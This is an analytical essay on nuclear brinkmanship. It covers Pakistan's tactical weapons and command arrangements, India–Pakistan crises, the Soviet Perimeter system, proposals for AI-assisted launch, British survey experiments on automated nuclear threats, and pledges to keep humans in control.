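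But using a small nuclear weapon may still lead to a much larger nuclear exchange. India's declared policy is massive retaliation, and the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood writes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) that India draws no distinction between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons. If India followed this policy, a Pakistani officer who destroyed a tank column with Nasr would bring about the destruction of Pakistan's cities. Kidwai replies that Pakistan could retaliate just as severely, so India ought to hold back. Each country can reasonably doubt the other's threat, whether Pakistan's to fire Nasr or India's to retaliate massively.

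*Nuclear Emulation* (Tasleem and Dalton, 2019) describes a Pakistani view that the added weapons keep deterrence credible and are not a new strategy. Kristensen and colleagues cite the paper's argument that Pakistan has to some extent copied NATO's Cold War strategy of flexible response without necessarily understanding how it would work.

### Thresholds that nobody has defined

Pakistan does not regularly publish official documents on its nuclear doctrine. In January 2002 Kidwai told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within. He did not say how large a part, or what would count as strangling. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, read the list as reassuring because it describes such extreme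 circumstances. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, so the account is well informed but hardly neutral. Other officials have described a much lower threshold. In 2016 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that Pakistan would not hesitate to use its tactical weapons if anyone stepped on its soil.

Sood accepts that ambiguity strengthens Pakistan's deterrent by making India less certain. But the ambiguity also lets India approach the limit in small steps. In April 2025 India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which guarantees most of Pakistan's river water, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. Suspending the treaty does not by itself stop the water, so it is hard to say whether India has come near the economic threshold.

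### Who could fire the weapons

Officially, Pakistan controls its nuclear weapons centrally. The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, whose members are senior civilians and officers. Its Strategic Plans Division plans nuclear operations, stores the weapons and controls their movement. In 2013 Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of the complex that builds Pakistan's missiles, said that Pakistan keeps each warhead in three or four parts at different places and assembles it only "at the eleventh hour". If that is right, no officer in the field could fire a nuclear weapon in peacetime, with or without locks on it.

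*Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, Narang's 2010 policy brief for the Belfer Center, argues that Pakistan cannot keep such tight control in a crisis and still have a believable threat. India might kill the members of the National Command Authority or cut their communications, so the weapons have to be usable without them. That requires giving weapons, and some authority, to the officers who would fire them. Narang thought strong coded locks unlikely, because Pakistan's communications might not be reliable enough to deliver the codes. Any locks Pakistan did have were probably early types that troops could bypass.

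On this account, India fears that the National Command Authority might order early use, or that a lower-level commander might "take matters into his own hands" and fire sooner than the authority would have wished. Ordering early use requires a leader willing to run an enormous risk, whereas a commander acting alone is one of the sources of chance that Schelling identified.

Narang infers what Pakistan does from what its strategy requires. Governments often don't do everything their strategies require, and Pakistan may accept a somewhat less believable threat to reduce the risk of losing control of a weapon. Yusuf and Zeb say that Pakistan would have to take several preparatory steps before it could use a nuclear weapon, and that there is no public evidence that it has started on them in any crisis. But Pakistan describes Nasr as a "quick response system", and a missile can't be fired quickly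 if its warhead is stored in pieces at four sites. Pakistan has not said at what point in a war it would make the choice it would have to make between speed and separate storage.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The prime minister chairs the body that decides on nuclear use | Law and official statements |
| Pakistan keeps its warheads in parts | A former official's statement in 2013 |
| Pakistan has deployed Nasr | American intelligence listings since 2013 |
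| Nasr units would receive warheads early in a war | Inference from the missile's range and purpose |
| The locks are weak or easy to bypass | Narang's inference from the needs of the posture |
| Field commanders have some authority to fire | The same inference, with no published order behind it |

Like President Johnson's denial of pre-delegation, Pakistan's claim to have excellent control of its weapons tends to reduce the fear of a rogue commander. But Pakistan also has to reassure US officials, who have worried for years about theft and loss of control. India can still discount these assurances, and Pakistan may not mind if it does.

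### The army's new nuclear commander

According to the Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026), Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a chief of defence forces and a commander of the National Strategic Command, who must be an army general. Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief, became chief of defence forces in December and kept his old post. The prime minister appoints the nuclear commander on the recommendation of the army chief and the chief of defence forces, both of whom are Munir, and no court can review the choice. On 24 July 2026 the post went to General Aamer Raza, until then the army's chief of general staff.

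Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) concludes that Munir gains full command over the Strategic Plans Division. According to a commentary in Asia Times, however, the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, and centralised control will remain unchanged once related laws are updated. These readings can both be true, because the prime minister can keep the legal right to refuse a launch while the officer who would have to obey owes his job to Munir. According to the EU asylum agency's *Pakistan Army*, the new commander reports through the army's chain of command.

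None of this shows what the commander of a Nasr battery could do on his own. Tighter control at the top may make it harder for anyone below to act alone. But if fewer people can give the order, an enemy would have to kill fewer people to stop it from being given. Eisenhower gave his commanders authority in advance because he feared such an attack.

### What India did and did not do

Pakistan's leaders believe their posture has held India back since 1998. The table compares five crises. Several involve the Line of Control, which separates the parts of Kashmir that India and Pakistan administer.

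| Crisis | What India did | What it refrained from | Explanations other than nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Fought to expel intruders from its side of the Line of Control | Attacking across the line | It could win locally and keep foreign sympathy |
| 2001–02 | Mobilised nearly 800,000 troops | Invading | Pakistan was ready first; American pressure; Pakistani action against militants |
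| Uri, 2016 | Announced raids across the line | Anything larger | Limited aims; Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
| Balakot, 2019 | Bombed a site inside Pakistan | The missile strikes it then threatened | Pakistan released a captured pilot; fear of conventional retaliation |
| May 2025 | Hit targets across Pakistan with missiles and drones | A ground offensive | It had made its point; American mediation |

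The mobilisation of 2001–02 is probably the best case for nuclear deterrence, because India had made serious preparations. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India reportedly planned to seize territory across the Line of Control. In late May 2002 Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days, and India eventually withdrew without fighting. However, Pakistan's army had taken up its positions before India's finished mobilising, so India had lost any chance of surprise. The United States also needed Pakistani air bases and supply routes for its war in Afghanistan and pressed hard for restraint, while Pakistan's crackdown on militants let India claim that the mobilisation had achieved something. President Musharraf's warning that an Indian attack would not have led to "a conventional war" can't explain the withdrawal, because he gave it in December 2002,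 after India had started to pull back.

India also did not strike Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008, in which gunmen killed more than 160 people. A former Indian army chief, Shankar Roychowdhury, said that Pakistan's nuclear threat had ruled out military action. Yet according to Yusuf and Zeb, neither government made a nuclear threat during the crisis. If nuclear risk restrained India, it was the risk that already existed rather than anything Pakistan did that month.

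That crisis also included an accident of the kind Schelling had in mind. A jailed al-Qaeda operative telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, posing as India's foreign minister, and threatened an imminent attack. Pakistan's military made extra preparations, and hours passed before the American secretary of state established that the call was a hoax.

Pakistan's nuclear posture no longer deters Indian attacks from the air, whatever else it may deter. Narang wrote in 2010 that limited Indian retaliation would be militarily futile and that anything more significant was ruled out. India has since carried out several attacks that fall between the two. Its raids in 2016 stayed close to the Line of Control. In February 2019 its aircraft struck beyond Kashmir, in Pakistan proper, for the first time since the war of 1971. On 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir,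 India hit nine sites that it linked to terrorism. Three nights later it struck at least eleven military sites, including major air bases.

Pakistan's threat may still deter an invasion. India did not attempt one in any of these crises, and Nasr is meant to counter a large invasion. But India also had less reason to invade once it could punish Pakistan from a distance. Better missiles alone might have produced the same pattern, as might a government that wanted to satisfy angry voters without occupying territory. *What Does it Take to Deter?* (Narang, 2013) argues that how much conflict a state can deter depends on its nuclear posture, not merely on having nuclear weapons. Very few states have adopted asymmetric escalation, though, and the article came out before India's three rounds of strikes.

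### Danger that grows with the size of the war

Both countries have exploited the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear rivals that feel safe from all-out war are freer to fight on a smaller scale. *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) traces the idea to a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Kargil seemed to confirm it. Pakistani forces moved into the heights within months of the nuclear tests, around the time the two prime ministers held a friendly summit in Lahore.

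In South Asia, however, a small attack is attractive to the weaker side only if a large war is dangerous and a small one is fairly safe. Suppose a minor incursion is worth 1 to Pakistan, a full-scale counteroffensive is worth 3 to India, and a nuclear war is worth −100 to either. If the counteroffensive carried no nuclear risk, India would launch it, and Pakistan would do better not to attack. If it carried a 5 per cent risk, it would be worth about −2.2 to India on average, so India would reply only locally. Pakistan would then gain from the incursion, as long as the local fighting carried a nuclear risk below about 1 per cent.

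India can use the same gap. If an air strike is worth 1 to India and carries a risk of 0.2 per cent, India gains about 0.8 on average by striking. To deter the strike with nuclear weapons, Pakistan would have to raise the risk above 1 per cent, perhaps by sending Nasr units into the field as soon as an Indian missile landed. That would also make Pakistan's own provocations more dangerous. Narang's brief adds that a terrorist group hoping to steal a nuclear weapon would have a reason to attack India, since weapons are easier to reach on the move than in storage.

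India also learned less from its strikes than it may seem. If Pakistan has a fixed threshold for deliberate nuclear use, India now knows that an attack on air bases falls below it. But an accident or a disobedient officer could still lead to nuclear use below that threshold.

### Why the strikes are short

The nuclear danger gives India a reason to act quickly. If each day of fighting carries a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war, the total risk is about 2 per cent after four days and about 30 per cent after ten weeks. Schram's model of how long wars last depends on the same effect. Cold Start adds to the need for speed, since its troops are supposed to reach their objectives before Pakistan's threshold is crossed and before foreign governments can intervene.

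A short war may be more dangerous per day, because the attacks are heavier and leaders have less time to think. In this example, a four-day war would have to be about seventeen times as dangerous per day to carry the same total risk as the ten-week one. Narang wrote that Indian politicians had time to overrule their generals in 1999, 2002 and 2008, and worried that a plan that depends on surprise would take that time away.

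*Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, is the fullest early account of that year's fighting and contains evidence for both views. Both governments acted with some care. India avoided military targets on the first night and called its strikes "non-escalatory", and Clary found no sign that crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace. But sparing Pakistan's air defences may have contributed to India's loss of several aircraft that night, which gives the Indian air force a reason to hit those defences first in any future conflict.

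Misunderstandings also accumulated. Pakistan publicly denied sending drones into India on the second night, so India's reply looked to Pakistanis like new aggression. Clary thinks that by the last night neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to respond.

Early on 10 May India struck Nur Khan air base, which is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division but more than a kilometre from its offices. Clary doubts that India was aiming at nuclear command. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command system might come next. If Pakistan's leaders did fear that, then within three days of the first strike they had the reason Narang describes for delegating authority.

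### An audience in Washington

The crisis ended about twelve hours after the strike on Nur Khan, with the United States passing messages between the two sides. On 8 May Vice President Vance had called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, before the heaviest strikes, he telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, because of intelligence that officials called alarming but did not describe. Clary suggests that Washington might have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. On the morning of 10 May Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, but three hours later the defence minister denied that any meeting was scheduled.

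Yusuf and Zeb argue that Pakistan has aimed its signals at Washington as much as at Delhi in every crisis since 2001. This looks a lot like the catalytic posture that Pakistan supposedly gave up in 1998. Signalling to Washington also makes sense in Schelling's terms. India has to give up something it wants to reduce the risk, whereas the United States only has to put pressure on two other governments, so a much smaller risk can get it to act. American intervention is therefore poor evidence that the risk frightened India.

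BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) describes the habit as outsourcing escalation control to third parties. It can make both sides bolder, because each expects someone to stop the fighting in time, though Washington nearly stayed out in 2025.

### A rocket force without nuclear warheads

Pakistan's main response to the 2025 fighting was conventional. *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals A Doctrinal Shift* (2026), from the Indian army think tank CLAWS, argues that deterrence had failed from Pakistan's point of view, and quotes an official of the Strategic Plans Division who said that deterrence fails by definition once somebody uses force. In August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command to fire conventional missiles deep into India. South Asian Voices (2025) notes that Pakistan had previously kept conventional and nuclear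 missiles together under the National Command Authority and valued the ambiguity. The new force answers to army headquarters through separate channels, and a commentary in War on the Rocks presents this separation as a way to control escalation.

The rocket force lets Pakistan answer air strikes with a weapon its leaders would be willing to use. It may also weaken the nuclear threat because, as Schelling warned, readiness for limited war offers the defender a lesser evil. If India expects Pakistan to answer its next strike with conventional rockets, it has less reason to fear a nuclear response, and perhaps less reason to limit itself to a strike.

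Even with separate commands, a nuclear launch can be hard to tell from a conventional one while the missile is in flight. Pakistan still has short-range missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and it tested one of them, Abdali, four days before India's first strikes in 2025. An Indian officer watching a launch on radar would have a few minutes to decide which command had fired.

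## Launch systems that are partly automated

Machines already do much of the work between the first sign of a missile and the order to respond. John Borrie, in a chapter of Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, compares a nuclear command system to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, and the other is what happens after a decision to launch. Both are highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people have so far kept for themselves. Partial automation covers any arrangement in which machines perform some of these steps and people perform the rest. For a threat, the important details are who can still stop a launch and how long that person has to do it.

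### From automatic warning to automatic launch

In the least automated of these systems, machines detect an attack and people decide how to respond. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) estimate the flight time at about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 15 for one fired from a submarine, and officers need part of that time to judge whether the warning is real. In June 1980, American warning computers showed 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. The national security adviser was preparing to tell President Carter, who would have had a few minutes to decide, when officers called back to say it was a false alarm.

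In a second arrangement, software also sorts the intelligence and suggests responses. The president has the same authority and the same few minutes, but now also has to catch the software's mistakes. People tend to trust computers too much (automation bias). Suppose the president would reject nine in ten false warnings after looking at the raw reports, but only five in ten once software has classified them as real. A false warning is then five times as likely to lead to a launch, even though the president's formal power to refuse is unchanged.

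In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired American general John Shanahan worries most about this indirect influence of artificial intelligence (AI). The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and a huge number of ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI helped produce the report in front of them.

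The table's range extends to systems that are fully automated once activated. In every case, the chance to stop ends at launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

| Arrangement | What machines do | Who can still stop a launch | Time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic warning | Detect and track missiles | The president, then the launch crews | A few minutes |
| Automatic advice | Also sort intelligence and suggest responses | The same people, if they notice a mistake | The same few minutes |
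| Soviet Perimeter system, in most accounts | Detect explosions, check for contact with leaders, relay the order | Leaders while in contact, then officers in a bunker | No known deadline for the officers |
| Preset response | Detect an attack, select an approved response, send the order | Only someone with an override, if there is one | Six minutes or less in the worst case |
| Full automation | Everything after activation | Only someone with an off switch, if there is one | Until the trigger condition occurs |

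A person's presence doesn't guarantee a working veto. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, argued that American missile crews who follow preset instructions in a bunker are part of an automated system. If that is right, the first arrangement has fewer vetoes than it appears to.

### How Perimeter works

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, and that the missile defences President Reagan had proposed would stop whatever the surviving forces launched. They could have prepared to launch at the first warning, but that would have meant trusting an early-warning network that was less extensive than the American one. Instead they turned to a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Combining the account by Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, with Borrie's gives roughly these steps:

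1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station cannot launch anything before it arrives.
2. **Sensors.** Instruments look for the seismic shocks, radiation and air pressure that nuclear explosions on Soviet territory would produce.
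3. **Communications check.** If the instruments register an explosion, the equipment tests whether the link to the leadership still works. Gizmodo reports a wait of 15 minutes to an hour if it does.
4. **Transfer of authority.** If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. **Launch.** The officers send up rockets that carry radio transmitters. For about 30 minutes these broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country, which can launch without their local crews.

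The Soviets rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984. A rocket fired from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed a launch order to a long-range missile, which left its silo 40 minutes later and flew towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights and saw what looked like an ordinary test.

Like the Norwegian directive of 1949, Perimeter takes the veto away from national leaders and leaves it with officers, so retaliation remains uncertain. If, for example, the sensors work 90 per cent of the time, the communications check 95 per cent and the rockets 90 per cent, and the officers obey 80 per cent of the time, the chance that everything works is about 62 per cent. Much of the remaining doubt comes from the officers, who would have to decide whether to kill millions of people on behalf of a government that no longer existed.

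### What outsiders disagree about

Accounts conflict on how much choice those officers have. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, says that Perimeter is only a way of transmitting launch orders when other lines are down, and has no automatic response. He thinks Blair confused missiles that can fire without their local crews with missiles that can fire without anybody's order.

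Borrie treats Dead Hand and Perimeter as separate systems and says Dead Hand could have used Perimeter. RAND describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders, which could still be true if officers in a bunker had to approve the launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired article, says one man had this authority, while Borrie says a small group did.

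The accounts can be partly reconciled, since in most of them somebody remains in the bunker. It is unclear whether that person exercises judgement or follows a checklist. Borrie quotes the journalist David Hoffman's suggestion that the duty officers were "just another cog", trained to act once the conditions were met. Nobody can settle this from the public record, which consists largely of interviews. Officers who have only taken part in drills may not know what they would do either.

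The system's current state is also unclear. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it. The journalist who wrote the Wired article told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was still in place but "on lower alert". Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said it had been improved and was functioning.

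### What secrecy cost

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, so the system had the same weakness as the hidden warheads in Cuba. If American planners had thought a surprise attack would leave only a 1 per cent chance of retaliation, they would have acted on that figure, even if Perimeter had raised the real chance to the 62 per cent in the invented example above.

At least one Soviet official understood this. Podvig published a 1985 Central Committee document in which Oleg Belyakov, the head of its military industry department, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system. Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Such a system would have been much closer to brinkmanship than Perimeter, because switching it on would have openly increased the danger and switching it off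 could have rewarded a concession. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never built it.

A system kept secret from the Americans could still help the Soviets in another way. Borrie reports that the Soviets expected Perimeter to add to stability, because leaders sure of retaliation could switch it on and wait instead of launching on a doubtful warning.

Lowther and McGiffin say, without giving a date, that the United States did become aware of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If they are right, not everyone learned of it. When the Wired author described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

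Even if Perimeter had been well known, it would have strengthened only the Soviet threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the homeland, which was already the most believable. It would not have made a Soviet threat over Berlin any more believable.

### The American dead hand debate

The United States' Emergency Rocket Communications System could also broadcast launch orders from the air, but Borrie writes that the Americans never built it into anything like Dead Hand because they feared an accident. Blair thought the difference was smaller than it looked, because American commanders had advance authority to retaliate under much the same conditions that would trigger Perimeter. In his view, the United States had its own version "with less technical gadgetry".

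In August 2019 Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. The president might then have no time to understand the attack, choose a response and get the order out. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fits it and direct the forces to carry it out. They stress that this goes well beyond Perimeter, which they call a "dead man" switch, because the software would assess the incoming attack itself.

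They also considered three alternatives:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many deaths before it responded.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike.
- It could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time as the Americans and a reason to negotiate.

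The article's claims are weaker than its title suggests. It says that AI is "no panacea", that software could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as it had from repeated games of Go, and that AI would probably relieve the shortage of time only slightly. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, nevertheless summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, which is fair if the president cannot cancel the chosen response.

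*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the fullest reply, argues that the threat hasn't changed much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it gives the president more time. Russia's Poseidon torpedo can't reach the headquarters of America's nuclear forces in Nebraska. Submarines have for decades been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington, which is why the government planned to disperse its leaders. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, beyond the reach of a surprise attack.

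O'Brien also doubts that the software would have reliable information. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began. The pieces on a Go board are always where they appear to be, but a computer that stops receiving data from a satellite can't reliably distinguish an attack from a fault. It may start a war by mistake if it treats missing data as a sign of attack, and may be no faster than the people it replaces if it doesn't. O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft, or submarines carrying sealed orders to be opened if the government is destroyed.

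The reply is persuasive about American forces, because a country whose submarines will survive a first strike does not have to respond within six minutes. It still needs someone alive with the authority to order retaliation, but sealed orders or pre-delegation can provide that without a computer. The reply is weaker for a country with few survivable weapons, because a first strike might both kill its leaders and destroy its arsenal.

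O'Brien does want AI to analyse intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two sightings until January 1963, after American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Kennedy could not be restrained by a risk he did not know about, and software that linked the photographs in time might have revealed it. Automated warning can therefore make a rival's threat more effective, as well as speeding up one's own forces.

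### Testing an automated threat on the British

Both Perimeter and the American proposal were meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack. A government could also automate a threat to avoid punishment for its own aggression, since fear of the consequences would not stop a computer from carrying the threat out. No government is known to have tried this, so *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) studied it with survey experiments in Britain.

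Respondents read about a crisis in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft anyway, and said whether Britain should take part.

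| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Design | Each read one version | Each read one version, in softer wording | Each read both, in the softer wording |
| Believed chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly higher with automation | About 39% either way |
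| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening Russia seemed, or on support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those attitudes close to their limits.

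The first study said explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second left out that sentence and its counterpart in the other version, because a real system might well include an override, and still found an effect on credibility. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a magazine article, puts the effect at over 13 points, apparently for the second study's larger sample, so the softer wording did not obviously weaken it.

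An earlier version of the research, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also reports results for a third threat, which did not explicitly mention using nuclear weapons. Respondents found it less credible than either explicit threat and were less willing to give in to it. This is further evidence against the advice to keep an enemy guessing, at least about whether there is a threat at all.

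### Why the politicians gave way without believing more

Automation made members of Parliament (MPs) less willing to fight, even though on average they thought nuclear use equally likely whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify to voters why they backed down.

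The first explanation works only if people dislike not knowing the odds, a dislike that Schelling's formula leaves out. Suppose an MP thinks the ordinary threat carries a 39 per cent risk, and that the automated threat is equally likely to carry a risk of 9 or 69 per cent. The average is 39 per cent in both cases, so a government that only weighed gains against losses would treat the two threats alike. Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. If leaders do too, a risk that nobody can calculate may coerce them more than a known risk of the same average size.

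There may be other reasons. The survey asked about the chance of at least one nuclear explosion, so an MP could have thought a first explosion equally likely in both versions but expected a computer to keep firing. Each MP also read both versions, which made the comparison obvious. Schwartz and Horowitz randomised the order and cite research supporting such designs, but with 117 respondents, a second study could easily find a smaller effect.

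The 39 per cent is hard to take literally. If a government believed that figure, then by Schelling's formula it should fight for Estonia only if its loss from a Russian nuclear strike would be less than about 1.6 times its gain from fighting. Survey respondents don't have to live with the result, and may give a figure that reflects alarm more than calculation. The difference between the two versions is more trustworthy than either number.

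### What the experiments show about partial control

The experiments compare a threat that a person controls with one that a computer controls. They test an ordinary human veto against something like Kahn's machine, but not the degrees of control in between. No participant read about officers in a bunker, a launch that Putin could cancel within ten minutes, or a device that fires one time in ten.

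The second study comes closest to testing partial automation, because its wording leaves room for an override. It suggests that automation can add credibility even if the threatener hasn't explicitly given up control. But respondents may simply have assumed that a system described as completely automated had no override. An experiment with several degrees of human control would be needed to show how much automation it takes, and whether the effect grows steadily or appears only once people believe nobody can intervene.

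Still, the answers suggest that a target can doubt an automatic threat just as it can doubt a leader's word. MPs read that the system was switched on and would launch as soon as it detected an attack, yet on average they put the chance that it would launch below 50%, so they saw a threat designed to be certain as one that left a good deal to chance.

Respondents in the public samples, but not the MPs, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely even if NATO held back. That would offset some of the extra pressure by making compliance less safe.

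The computer in this scenario would also have a much harder task than Perimeter's. Perimeter detects nuclear explosions on home soil, which are hard to mistake for anything else. Strike aircraft moving towards Estonia might be attacking, exercising or patrolling, and the computer would have to determine which before starting a nuclear war.

Every respondent also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to establish this for itself. It would have reason to doubt a claim of automation, since leaders rarely like to give up control, and a state can gain by making the claim falsely if automation brings an advantage. If British officials gave the claim a one-in-three chance of being true, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point effect would shrink to about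 4 points. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a claim doesn't have to be certain to have an effect. This is reasonable, but their experiments could not show it because they did not vary how sure respondents were. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

### Promises to keep people in control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the United Nations that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that their statement doesn't mention AI. A draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI included similar language, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

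In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following March the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, but said his command would use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia, the country in their scenario, has made no such pledge.

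In September 2026, American and Chinese experts proposed safeguards that would build on the 2024 principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that two Democratic members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, also asked President Trump to get a commitment from Xi on launch decisions.

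Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen that November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes (The News International, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

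The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Perimeter would satisfy it, since officers in a bunker are involved. Defenders of the Lowther and McGiffin proposal could argue that a president who chose the responses months beforehand is involved too. A promise that ruled out either system would have to specify who can refuse a launch, and at what point. Only the 2022 text also covers the information leaders use to decide, where Shanahan sees the less obvious danger.

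Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow computers that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding ban that each country would also write into its own law, though they admit it might be impossible to verify. A ban might still discourage the kind of coercion they studied, because a state that wants to frighten a rival with an automated system has to announce it, and a signatory that did so would reveal its own violation. The ban would do less against a system like Perimeter, which its owners thought worth having even if nobody else knew about it.

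## Whether rivals can see and price the risk from partly autonomous AI

A deliberately created risk influences a rival only if the rival knows about the risk, has some idea of its size, and believes that its own conduct raises or lowers it. Schelling's black box, with its announced odds and demands, meets all three conditions. Software that sorts warnings, steers a drone or starts a launch is much harder to demonstrate to a rival.

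### Knowing how much the software decides

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a system's level of autonomy is "not directly observable". In a satellite photograph, a drone that attacks only when an operator approves looks just like one that picks its own targets. The owner may be able to turn one into the other by changing a setting, so an inspector's findings could be out of date within hours.

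A rival that sees a person at the controls still can't be sure how much that person decides, because they may approve whatever the software recommends. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure a ready-made menu of responses. How much judgement operators add depends partly on who they are. Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a similar sample of the public in several countries, and found that the cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated. To judge how much control people have, a rival would therefore need to know how the operators were trained as well as what their orders say.

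Schwartz and Horowitz think an owner is highly unlikely to show an enemy the code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. An enemy that knew exactly what the software classifies as an attack could attack in some other way, or feed the software false signs of an attack. Even if the owner did disclose the code, an outsider could not easily confirm that the system was running it.

Rivals are left with the owner's word, and the owner has a reason to lie, because a government that falsely claims to have automated its launch decisions gets whatever leverage the claim brings without risking a malfunction. Suppose that one in ten of the governments that could gain from such a claim really has automated, and says so. If a third of the others bluff, one claim in four is true. If all of them bluff, one in ten is true, the same odds a rival would have assumed before hearing the claim.

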